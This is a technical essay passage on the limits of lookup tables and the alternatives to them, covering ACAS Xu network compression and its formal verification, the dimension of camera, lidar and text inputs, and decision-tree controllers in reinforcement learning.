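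A network's average agreement with a table can hide errors in the states that matter most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published prototype networks with the ACAS Xu tables they had encoded. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it called for a turn. Some of this gap may come from differences between tables rather than copying errors. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the prototype networks came from an early version of the table, and Boniol and colleagues' tables have a different grid.

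### Making the network enumerable again

An inspector cannot read a network entry by entry, because each parameter affects the scores in many states at once. Comparing the network with the table at all 120 million grid points does not check the new scores the network calculates between those points. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, points out that simulating 1.5 million encounters cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested states.

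Reluplex is also the name of the paper's verification algorithm, which searches for an input that would make the network violate a stated property. If no such input exists, the property holds for the whole continuous range. Each unit either outputs zero or passes on its sum, and the search may have to consider both cases for every unit, so a prototype network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good algorithms eliminate most of them, but in the worst case the time needed still grows exponentially with the number of units.

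Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid this search by rounding each input to the nearest value on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and check the outputs. Because this check runs the same program that will be used in practice, it also accounts for rounding in the network's own arithmetic, which many verifiers treat as exact.

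Two networks were trained for one combination of vertical time and previous advisory. The five remaining inputs had 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 values, which makes 860,672 states. ReluVal, a verifier that bounds a network's outputs over whole ranges of inputs, was used for comparison.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers × units per layer | 5 × 50 | 7 × 100 |
| ReluVal, one property | 0.62 seconds | 171 seconds |
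| Running the network on every state | 0.38 seconds | 0.87 seconds |

The enumeration ran on one processor core, while ReluVal used several. A single enumeration can check any number of properties, with extra time only for testing each condition. Its running time depends mainly on the number of states and only weakly on the size of the network, whereas ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network.

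As with a table, this advantage disappears as inputs are added. Jia and Rinard's grid has 35 combinations of vertical time and previous advisory, so enumerating a full set of small networks would take about 13 seconds. Five more inputs with 14 values each would raise that to 84 days. Unlike a table, the network would need little extra memory for the added inputs, so an aircraft could run a network with far more inputs than could be checked exhaustively.

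Rounding also removes the smooth behaviour between grid points that Julian and colleagues credited for the network's better results. A finer grid would recover some of that smoothness but increase the number of states to check.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Even if every decision looks correct, the aircraft may not stay apart, because the outcome depends on the sequence of advisories and how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 prototype networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns exactly and immediately as advised, and an intruder that flies straight. Both aircraft keep a constant speed. Each encounter starts with the intruder just outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres).

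Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near misses, which they divided into 1.27 million groups by position, heading, speed, previous advisory and vertical motion. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the near miss, then repeated the step. If no earlier states remain, the near misses in that group cannot happen. If the calculation reaches a permitted starting state, it has found a path to a near miss. They rounded the state to keep the number of cases finite, so they replayed each path on the original networks without rounding.

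The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, a faster intruder approaches an aircraft from behind. The aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back into danger. A system can cause failures like this and still reduce the total number of near misses, so an average over simulations may not reveal them.

Some of these failures are also hard to find by random simulation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near misses on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one near miss in every 14 batches of that size. None of these simulations produced near misses at speeds as extreme as those the backward search found.

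The failures depend strongly on speed. Bak and Tran proved the rounded networks safe in 32 minutes when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they found a failure of the original networks at 964 feet per second. Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved closed-loop safety for simpler networks, with the two aircraft fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran could also prove the rounded prototype networks safe at those speeds.

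Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so it's unclear which failures come from copying it into networks and which were already in the table. Before one near miss, the network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause, and a table with matching scores at both ends would not have the problem.

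The table may share other failures. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but already too late. A perfect copy of a table with the same range might do no better, since minimising expected cost does not guarantee separation in every encounter. The same backward search could test the table directly, because it needs only the controller's output for each rounded state. However, the original training data are not public. Jia and Rinard report that regulatory restrictions prevented Julian and colleagues from sharing them.

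### Keeping part of the table as a safety net

A hybrid controller can combine a network with the table entries that the network might get wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed one for ACAS Xu, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The designers divide the input space into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid values. For each box, a verifier determines which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. If the verifier cannot confirm that these agree with the table, the table's entries for that box go into a store called the safety net. In flight, the controller checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the current state is not there.

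The combined controller therefore agrees with the table throughout the verified region, including between grid points. This helps with certification because the table can serve as the controller's specification. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies a structured argument of this kind to ACAS Xu. However, agreement with the table does not rule out near misses that the table allows.

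The 2021 verification fixed both speeds and assumed vertical separation was already lost, so it covered only a small part of the problem: 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. Published figures for the size of the hybrid conflict. Christensen and colleagues report 122 to 218 megabytes, nearly all of it for the networks. Boniol and colleagues, citing a later thesis, give at least 65 megabytes per table, nearly all of it for the safety net. Neither figure shows that a full system would meet the 120-megabyte target.

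Christensen and colleagues built their own hybrids for two simplified open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each state where the advisory was wrong. The horizontal hybrid takes up 4.8 megabytes (in binary units) and the vertical one 223 megabytes. The vertical networks need only 1.4 megabytes and are right in 97.8% of states. Correcting the other 2.2% takes about 150 times as much memory as the networks, partly because each stored exception must include the state it applies to. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a denser file format would reduce the total to about 20 megabytes.

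Comparing the hybrids with a full table overstates the memory they save, because these networks learned only which advisory is best, not the scores. A plain list with one byte per state would hold the same advisories in about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one, less than either hybrid in its present form. The full ACAS Xu has far more states than the simplified system, so the results demonstrate a method but do not predict the size of a real installation. The guarantee applies only if the controller first rounds its inputs to the grid.

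### What the original table makes possible

A neural network is one way to save memory in ACAS Xu, but there are others. Boniol and colleagues encoded their tables as binary decision diagrams. These resemble decision trees that test one bit of the input at a time, but they merge branches that lead to identical decisions, so they store each repeated pattern once. The five diagrams take up 12 megabytes in total, compared with 944 megabytes for each table, and give the same advisory as the tables in every grid state. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the scores, so the diagrams can handle only one intruder. But even a plain list of the same advisories, at three bits each, would take about 170 megabytes.

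The table also makes the network much easier to train and check. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same complete set of states. This would be a serious mistake in most machine learning, because a network can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones. But these networks are meant to memorise the table, and there are no new states once the controller rounds its inputs. Every error can therefore be found and replaced with the correct advisory from the table.

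Nobody has a table of all possible camera images of the road with the correct distance and closing speed for each, so engineers train a network on a sample of labelled images and test it on another. The test can estimate how often the network is wrong on similar images, but it cannot identify every image the network will get wrong. A safety net could store corrections only for images already collected and labelled, and a vehicle on the road will almost never receive exactly the same image again.

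## What dimension means for a camera, a lidar or a text

The size of a lookup table for a camera depends on what its cells represent. Suppose an aircraft carries a camera to look for other aircraft, and each image is 640 × 480 with three colour values per pixel. The ambient dimension of the image is the number of readings in it, here 921,600. The dimension of the state is the number of state variables, such as the seven of ACAS Xu. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the images that occur in practice vary. These images vary with the position of the other aircraft, but also with the height of the sun, the shape of the clouds and the dirt on the lens.

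The ambient dimension follows from the camera's data sheet, and designers choose the state variables when they define the task. The intrinsic dimension is much less certain because researchers have to estimate it from samples, and estimates for the same set of images can differ by a factor of ten.

### The table-driven taxi

*Intelligent Agents* works out the size of a table over raw camera data. It imagines an automated taxi whose whole controller is one lookup table. The right action may depend on earlier frames, so the input is everything the camera has recorded since the trip began. If there are P possible frames and the trip lasts T frames, the table needs

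P + P² + … + P^T

entries, one for every sequence of every length. The last term is so much larger than the others that they hardly matter.

The book's camera has 640 × 480 pixels with 24 bits of colour each, which makes 7,372,800 bits per frame and about 10^2,219,000 possible frames. For comparison, the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Camera data are already discrete, so the count of possible frames is exact and does not depend on a choice of grid. At 30 frames per second, an hour of driving has 108,000 frames, or about 8 × 10¹¹ bits. There are therefore about 10^(2.4 × 10¹¹) possible hour-long recordings, a number that would take 240 gigabytes to write out at one byte per digit. The book prints a slightly larger exponent, 2.5 × 10¹¹.

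Russell and Norvig give four reasons why such a table must fail. No device could store it, no designer would have time to create it, and no controller could learn all the entries from experience. Even if the environment were simple enough for a table of practical size, the designer would have no guidance on how to fill it in.

A small enough table would solve the problems of storage, time and experience, but its designers would still need a way to work out the entries. Dynamic programming could fill the ACAS X tables because their designers could write down the probability of each next state after each action. No comparable formula gives the probability of each next image after the driver brakes. A simulator or a trained video model can generate plausible next images, but the table's entries would then depend on a program far harder to inspect than the table itself.

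Simplifying a camera's input still leaves the table too large. The book also describes a vacuum-cleaning robot with four possible readings, which can ignore its history and so shrink its table from roughly 4^T entries to 4. If the taxi did the same, the exponent would fall from 240 billion to 2.2 million, but a single frame would not show how fast the gap to the next car is closing. Lowering the resolution is not enough either, since an image 16 pixels square, with each pixel either black or white, has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible versions.

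### Laser scans and sentences

A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A simple lidar, such as a warehouse robot might carry, sweeps a single beam in a flat circle. If it takes one reading per degree and rounds each to one of 100 distances, it can return 100³⁶⁰ different scans. Lidars for cars have much finer resolution. Suppose one has 64 beams that each take 2,000 readings per turn and measure distances of up to 120 metres in steps of 2 centimetres. One scan then has 128,000 readings with 6,000 possible values each.

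| Input | Readings | Values per reading | Possible inputs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu state | 7 | 14 | 10^8 |
| Text of 18 words | 18 | 50,000 | 10^85 |
| Flat laser scan | 360 | 100 | 10^720 |
| Scan from a 64-beam lidar | 128,000 | 6,000 | 10^484,000 |
| Camera frame | 921,600 | 256 | 10^2,219,000 |

A text has few dimensions, one per word, but each can take many values. With a vocabulary of V words, there are V^n texts of n words. If V is 50,000, there are 2.5 billion two-word texts, 3 × 10²³ five-word texts, and more 18-word texts than atoms in the observable universe.

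Language engineers nevertheless used tables for decades. An n-gram model stores how often each sequence of n words occurs, and predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. Such a table is practical only because it leaves out nearly every possible sequence. In 2006 Google released counts from about a trillion words of web text. The counts covered 1.2 billion five-word sequences that each occurred at least 40 times, out of about 5 × 10³⁵ possible with the vocabulary of 13.6 million words.

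If a sequence is missing from the table, the model uses a shorter one. This works fairly well for guessing the next word, but it would be dangerous in a controller that takes instructions. Given the sentence "Do not, unless the tower has cleared you, begin to descend", a table indexed by the last five words would use only "cleared you, begin to descend", which leaves out the "not".

In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table. It covers everything a judge could type in a conversation of fixed length, such as an hour, and stores one sensible reply for each point in each possible conversation. A machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would seem intelligent to the judge, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that behaviour alone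 cannot establish intelligence. His argument only requires the table to be logically possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that such a table could not physically exist for a conversation of any real length. A machine that does well in such a conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up replies. The two positions are compatible, but an engineer building the table faces the limit Shieber pointed out.

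In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter for a reader who knows the preceding text. On that estimate, there are around 2^c likely texts of c characters. By the time the judge has typed 266 characters, or about 45 words, the table must hold replies to some 10⁸⁰ different inputs. If gibberish is included, 266 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space give about 10³⁸¹ inputs.

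### The small share of images that occur

The camera and lidar counts include no such allowance. They cover every image the pixels could form, and nearly all of these look like television static. A table needs no entries for images that no camera will ever record, so it could be vastly smaller. Chapman made essentially this objection to Ginsberg's counting argument in 1989.

The underlying idea, now called the manifold hypothesis, is that images of real scenes lie on or near smooth, curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the hypothesis controversial but repeat two arguments for it from a textbook by Ian Goodfellow and others. The first is that randomly chosen pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture, and the second is that every real image has close neighbours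 that differ only slightly, for instance in brightness or contrast.

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) defines the box-counting dimension, which connects dimension to table size. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of boxes of side ε that cover the data. If N(ε) grows as 1/ε^d as ε shrinks, the dimension is d. A curve drawn across a square has dimension 1 because halving ε doubles the number of boxes needed to cover it, whereas the whole square has dimension 2 because it needs four times as many. N(ε) is also roughly the number of cells in a table that omits empty cells, so the exponent in that table's size is the intrinsic dimension rather than the ambient dimension.

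The definition applies to all the images a camera might record, which no one can list. A finite collection has no intrinsic dimension of its own. Binnie and colleagues point out that a single curve can always pass through every point in a dataset, which would make any collection of images one-dimensional. A table along that curve would be a numbered list of the stored images, and a new image would almost certainly not be on it.

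### Estimates from neighbouring images

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension treat each image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, and look at how its neighbours are spaced. In d dimensions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows as r^d. Pope and colleagues used a formula based on this growth:

estimate = 1 / (average of log(T_k / T_j) for j = 1 to k − 1)

Here T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest image, and k is the number of neighbours considered. The estimate is 2.2 if the three nearest images are at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and 12.8 if they are at 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. To get one figure for a whole dataset, the researchers averaged the logarithms over all images before taking the inverse.

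| Images | Readings per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The ranges come from varying the number of neighbours between 3 and 20. If the estimates are right, photographs with 150,528 readings vary in only a few dozen independent ways.

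The researchers tested the method on pictures of dogs made by a network that turns 128 adjustable numbers into a picture. When they held all but ten of these numbers fixed, the dimension could be at most ten, and the estimate was close to ten. When they left 64 or all 128 free, the estimate never rose above about 32. That may not be an error, because the pictures may vary in fewer independent ways than there are free numbers. But they also added noise with 256 independent directions to the CIFAR-10 images, which made the true dimension at least 256, and the estimate was only 20 to 28. They thought the likely cause was too few images.

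Tests on data of known dimension show the same bias. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports that the neighbour formula gave 36 for a 70-dimensional shape, while some other methods came close to 70. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on spheres, and five underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. Noise raised every method's estimate.

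In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of the surface of real images using a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. If someone adds a little noise to a real image, the model's correction points back towards the surface, almost at right angles to it. They collected many such corrections around one image and counted the independent directions among them. Subtracting that count from the number of pixels gives the number of directions that run along the surface, which is its dimension.

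On synthetic images with 100 dimensions, this method gave 98 and 100, while the neighbour formula gave 34 to 40. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The neighbour formula gave 13 or 14 for the whole dataset. As a further check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained networks to compress each digit into a fixed number of values and rebuild it. The rebuilt digits were still improving rapidly at 14 values and levelled off only around 152.

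*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also used a diffusion model and estimated an average dimension of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for a similar set of clothing pictures. The researchers caution that no one knows the true values for real images, and that their estimates depend strongly on the type of network. Even so, the low figures for photographs look doubtful. If a small grey image of one handwritten digit varies in more than 100 ways, a street scene probably varies in far more than 43.

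Intrinsic dimension also depends on scale. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with the surface of a doughnut, which has two dimensions up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. At the finest scale, random sensor noise makes every pixel vary independently, so the intrinsic dimension of a camera's images equals the ambient dimension. At a coarser scale, the noise disappears, but so do small details of the scene, which may include a distant aircraft.

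Published figures for the dimension of text describe how the words of a single text are spread out after a language network has processed them, not how many different texts a table would have to cover. Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues reported in 2023 that human writing has an intrinsic dimension of about 9 in several languages with alphabets and about 7 in Chinese. They passed each text through a trained network, which turned every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, and measured the dimension of the resulting cloud of points.

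### What a grid of that dimension would cost

Suppose that a controller could somehow read the intrinsic coordinates of an image directly. Its table would then have these sizes:

| Coordinates | Corresponds to | Cells at 2 values each | Cells at 14 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Lowest estimate for MNIST | 128 | 105 million |
| 13 | Highest MNIST estimate by Pope and colleagues | 8,192 | 8 × 10^14 |
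| 26 | Lowest estimate for ImageNet | 67 million | 6 × 10^29 |
| 43 | Highest estimate for ImageNet | 8.8 trillion | 2 × 10^49 |
| 130 | Diffusion estimate for MNIST | 10^39 | 10^149 |

On the most favourable estimate, a table for handwritten digits would be about as large as the one for ACAS Xu. For photographs, even the lowest estimate gives a table too large to store at the resolution of ACAS Xu. A data centre could easily store the 43-dimensional table if each coordinate had only two values, since it would take up 8.8 terabytes at one byte per cell. But it could then only distinguish "near" from "far" and "slow" from "fast", which is coarser than the braking table.

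### Finding the coordinates

Even if the intrinsic dimension of the camera's images were seven, the controller would have to convert 921,600 readings into those seven coordinates before it could look anything up. Knowing the number of coordinates does not help with this conversion. The manifold hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that images lie on *unknown* low-dimensional surfaces, for example in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025).

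The conversion would be simple if the surface were flat. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the flat space that best fits the data. Each coordinate is then a weighted sum of the readings, so an inspector could see how much each pixel contributes. But moving objects produce curved surfaces. If one pixel lights up in a row of 100 dark pixels, a single number, the position of the bright pixel, describes the image completely. Yet the 100 possible images, as vectors, are perpendicular to one another, so no flat space of fewer than 99 dimensions contains them all. An aircraft crossing the camera's view has a similar effect.

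Experiments show that flat methods can greatly overestimate dimension. Stanczuk and colleagues applied a version of principal component analysis to synthetic images of blurred spots with ten true dimensions, and it found 136. For MNIST it found 706, close to the full 784. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes that the flat dimension can be as large as the ambient one when the causes of variation are entangled. Its solution, DeepMDS, trains a neural network to find the coordinates from the output of another image-processing network.

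Random projection is a general way to reduce dimension without training. It computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the original ones, using random weights. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says that any N points fit into about 8 ln(N) / ε² dimensions if the distances between them may change by a fraction ε, and a random projection usually achieves this. For a million images and a 10% change in distances, it needs about 11,000 coordinates. Allowing a 50% change reduces that to about 440, which is still far too many for a table.

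A low intrinsic dimension makes the conversion easier to learn from examples. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. The networks needed more training pictures when more of the generator's inputs were free to vary, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels per side made almost no difference. The manifold hypothesis may therefore help explain why networks can learn to process images, but it does not specify the coordinates that a table's designer would need.

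### One aircraft in changing light

Another problem is that the distance between two images has little to do with whether they call for the same action. Suppose an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is 2 kilometres away, and the camera's 640 columns of pixels span 60 degrees. The aircraft is then about three pixels wide and perhaps one pixel high, so with three colours per pixel it affects nine readings. If each reading differs from the surrounding sky by 100 brightness levels out of 255, removing the aircraft would move the image by √(9 × 100²) = 300 units in pixel space.

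If the aircraft stays where it is but slightly brighter sunlight raises every reading by one level, the image moves by √921,600 = 960 units, more than three times as far, although no one would notice the change. A controller that looked up the closest stored image could therefore match a picture of an aircraft with one of an empty sky. ACAS Xu can safely use the nearest entry only because states that are close together usually call for the same advisory.

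Better coordinates would separate the aircraft from the light, but some of them would still have to describe the light. Suppose eight numbers describe the conditions: the height and direction of the sun, the haze, the cloud cover, the camera's exposure, and the size and two-dimensional position of a speck of dirt on the lens. At 14 values each, these allow 1.5 billion combinations, all with the same aircraft at the same range. A table over the intrinsic coordinates needs a cell for each combination, all containing the same action, while a table over the state needs only one cell. Describing real clouds would take more than one number and so add many more cells to the first table.

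The perception stage, the part of a pipeline that turns observations into an estimate of the state, therefore has to discard the light, the clouds and the dirt and keep only what matters for the decision. Even a perfect perception stage could not always recover the state from a single image. An aircraft covers the same pixels as one twice as large and twice as far away, and three dark pixels may be an aircraft or a speck of dirt. A second image may not be enough to tell an aircraft from a speck, because both stay in the same place in the picture if the aircraft is on a straight collision course, and the aircraft does not look noticeably larger until it is close.

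In some settings, engineers can write the conversion by hand. *Intelligent Agents* mentions a robot that inspects only familiar kinds of part on a conveyor belt under constant lighting. The intrinsic dimension is low because someone has deliberately removed most of the variation. Lidar makes one conversion easy even outdoors, because its readings are already distances. The smallest reading among the beams that point along the lane gives the distance to the nearest surface, and the change from one scan to the next gives the closing speed. A few lines of code can reduce 128,000 readings to the two inputs of the braking table. But the nearest surface may be a stopped car, a drifting plastic bag or spray from a lorry, and a controller using the table would brake for all of them.

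## What trees, small tables and networks can do with raw sensor data

A lookup table has a cell for every combination of input values, but a decision tree has branches only for the tests it performs. If the braking tree received all 921,600 readings of a camera image along with the distance and closing speed, it would still need only five tests, none of them on the image. Extra inputs do not enlarge a tree unless the action depends on them. By Ginsberg's counting argument, most functions of many inputs have no small tree, but the rule for a particular task may be an exception. The sizes calculated for tables over camera images therefore do not show whether a tree could read those images directly.

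### Thresholds on single pixels

A tree test on a state variable, such as whether the distance is under 25 m, means the same thing in every situation. If the input is an image, the tree might instead test whether the pixel in row 200, column 300 is darker than 90, and the meaning of the result depends on where the objects are in the picture.

The distant aircraft described earlier is three pixels wide and one pixel high. Suppose the sky is so even that any pixel below a certain brightness must belong to an aircraft. If the aircraft moves three pixels sideways, every pixel it covered now shows sky, so tests on those pixels no longer detect it. Before the tree can classify the sky as empty, it has to test at least one pixel in every place the aircraft could be. Testing every third pixel takes 213 tests in each of 480 rows, or 102,240 in all. Training must also include examples for each of these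 tests, because a branch for one position doesn't help at another. In a real sky, the thresholds would also have to change with the light.

The problem remains even when the object's position is fixed if the evidence is spread over many pixels. Suppose each pixel in a patch is either bright or dark. Each is bright with probability 0.6 when an object is present and 0.4 when there is none, independently of the others, and both cases are equally common. The best rule is to count the bright pixels and decide that an object is present if they are the majority. A tree cannot keep a running count, so it needs a separate branch for each sequence of pixel values until either bright or dark pixels are certain to be the majority. For 2m − 1 pixels, the tree needs exactly (2m)! / (m!)² end points, whatever order it reads them in.

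| Pixels read | Correct answers | End points in the tree | Cells in a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 68% | 20 | 32 |
| 9 | 73% | 252 | 512 |
| 25 | 85% | 10.4 million | 33.6 million |
| 49 | 92% | 126 trillion | 563 trillion |

For 25 pixels, the tree is almost a third as large as the table. A single neural network unit can apply the same rule by adding the 25 readings and comparing the sum with 12.5.

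Training data also run out quickly, because each test divides the remaining examples between two branches. If the splits are even, 20 tests reduce a million examples to about one per end point. A tree trained on a million images can therefore combine evidence from only about 20 pixels along each path.

In one respect, real images are easier than this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A standard tree on raw pixels gets roughly 88% of the MNIST digits right. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees trained on different random samples, reached 96.8% in a 2017 comparison by Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ji Feng. But MNIST digits are centred and scaled, so a given pixel has much the same role in each image. On CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles vary in position, size and colour, a random forest in the same comparison got only 50.2% right.

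### A lower bound for additive functions

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a general result about evidence spread over many inputs. An additive function is a sum of separate functions of single inputs:

f(x) = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_s(x_s)

Here s is the number of inputs that matter. The total brightness of a patch of pixels is an additive function in which each φ returns its pixel's value. The training data are n noisy measurements of f. The tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average of the measurements in a box for every point in it.

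The expected squared error of such a tree is at least

(average variance of f within a box) + (number of boxes) × σ² / 2n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Smaller boxes reduce the first term but increase the second, because each average then rests on fewer measurements. As f changes along all s inputs, the tree has to cut all of them. Boxes with sides of length δ leave a variance proportional to δ², but there are about 1/δ^s of them. Even with the best compromise, the error shrinks no faster than 1/n^(2/(s+2)). The full proof works out how large a box can be before f varies too much inside it, then counts the boxes needed.

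A method designed for additive functions can estimate each φ from all the data, and its error can shrink as 1/n^(2/3) regardless of s. Such a method needs 2.8 times as many measurements to halve its error at that rate. A tree whose error shrinks at the rate in the bound needs 23 times as many if seven inputs matter, and about 11,600 times as many for a patch of 25 pixels.

A better training algorithm would not avoid this, because the bound holds even if someone who already knows f chooses the boxes. Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging, because each prediction uses only the measurements in its own box and ignores information about the same inputs from other boxes. Their simulations used 50 inputs, of which 10 or 20 affected the output. The error of single trees fell at nearly the predicted rate. The error of random forests fell markedly faster, though still more slowly than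 with the best methods for additive functions.

The theorem covers trees that use one set of data to choose the boxes and another to compute the averages, but ordinary trees behaved similarly in the simulations. The theorem also assumes that the inputs fill a region with as many dimensions as there are inputs. This is a more serious limitation for images, because real images lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, so the theorem does not establish how many images a tree would need. The two-part formula for the error holds for any distribution of inputs, including images.

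### Tree controllers that read coordinates

Trees make good controllers when an earlier step has turned the image into coordinates. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to copy a neural network. The network first learns the task by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. The tree then plays, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. VIPER adds these examples to its training data, fits a new tree and repeats. It samples a state more often if the worst action there would lose a lot of reward, so the tree's branches mainly cover such states.

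In the video game Pong, the teacher network took images as input, while the tree took eight numbers extracted from those images (seven by the paper's count): the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the teacher did. Without the extra weight on critical states, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to get the same score.

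The tree was also much faster to check. For five random states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. The verifier Reluplex, applied to a network with the same inputs, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

They could not prove that the tree always wins at Pong, because they had no model of the game's motion. They wrote a model for a simplified version, with five inputs and a wall in place of the opponent, and trained a 31-node tree to play it. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. After either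 change, the verifier proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

Some tasks need larger trees even with good coordinates. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Trees grow partly because many decisions depend on comparing coordinates, such as whether the ball in Pong is above or below the paddle. Tests on single coordinates handle these comparisons poorly, as they did the slanted boundaries in the ACAS Xu table.

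In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) allowed each test in a tree to use either one input or the difference between two. Their trees played eight Atari games using object coordinates read from the game's memory. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teacher networks in six of the games. Trees without the differences did not come close to the teachers' performance, even with many nodes.

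Using differences between pairs of inputs works only when there are few inputs. Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 coordinates in this study, which make about 14,700 pairs, and training on games of this size ran out of memory. Removing coordinates that never change left 54, or about 1,400 pairs. A camera image with 921,600 readings would have about 425 billion pairs, and the difference between two pixels at fixed positions would still depend on where the object is.

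Coordinates also let people understand and edit a tree's tests. The Pong tree used the opponent's height in one test, because that height was almost perfectly correlated with the ball's during training. As a result, the tree would play badly against an opponent that stood still. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and the edited tree played well against both kinds of opponent without retraining. However, a tree cannot respond to anything missing from its list of inputs. In Seaquest, for example, it cannot learn when to surface for air if the list leaves out the oxygen gauge.

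Trees can be trained directly from the reward, without a network to copy. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with trees of at most 16 leaves, refitting the whole tree after every 10,000 steps of experience. They tested 17 tasks with between 1 and 27 inputs, chosen because each input was informative by itself, unlike the pixels of an image. In balancing a pole on a cart, their tree did as well as the best network. Tic-tac-toe had the most inputs, 27, which presumably record which of three states each of the nine squares is in. It is the closest of the 17 tasks to an image, since no single square shows who is winning. Against a random opponent, their tree scored 0.86 on average, the best network 0.98, and a VIPER tree of the same maximum size 0.67.

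In the largest comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small controllers to copy expert networks on 16 tasks. The controllers were weighted sums, trees with 4 to 128 nodes, trees with tests on differences, and very small neural networks. For each task, they set a score that counted as solving it, then ran the best controller of each type for another 100 episodes.

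| Task | Inputs | Score needed | Solved by any small controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,000 | yes |
| Pong | 20 | 14 | yes |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | no |

The small networks also failed on Seaquest, so the failure there does not show that trees are worse than networks. It also does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs, because Seaquest has 18 possible actions, compared with 6 in Pong, and only about 400 of the 40,000 controllers were for Atari games. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs best predicted how much computation a good small controller needed, but with only 16 tasks this is weak evidence. Even Seaquest's 180 inputs are object coordinates, not the 100,800 colour values in one frame of an Atari game.

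### Inputs named by a vision-language model

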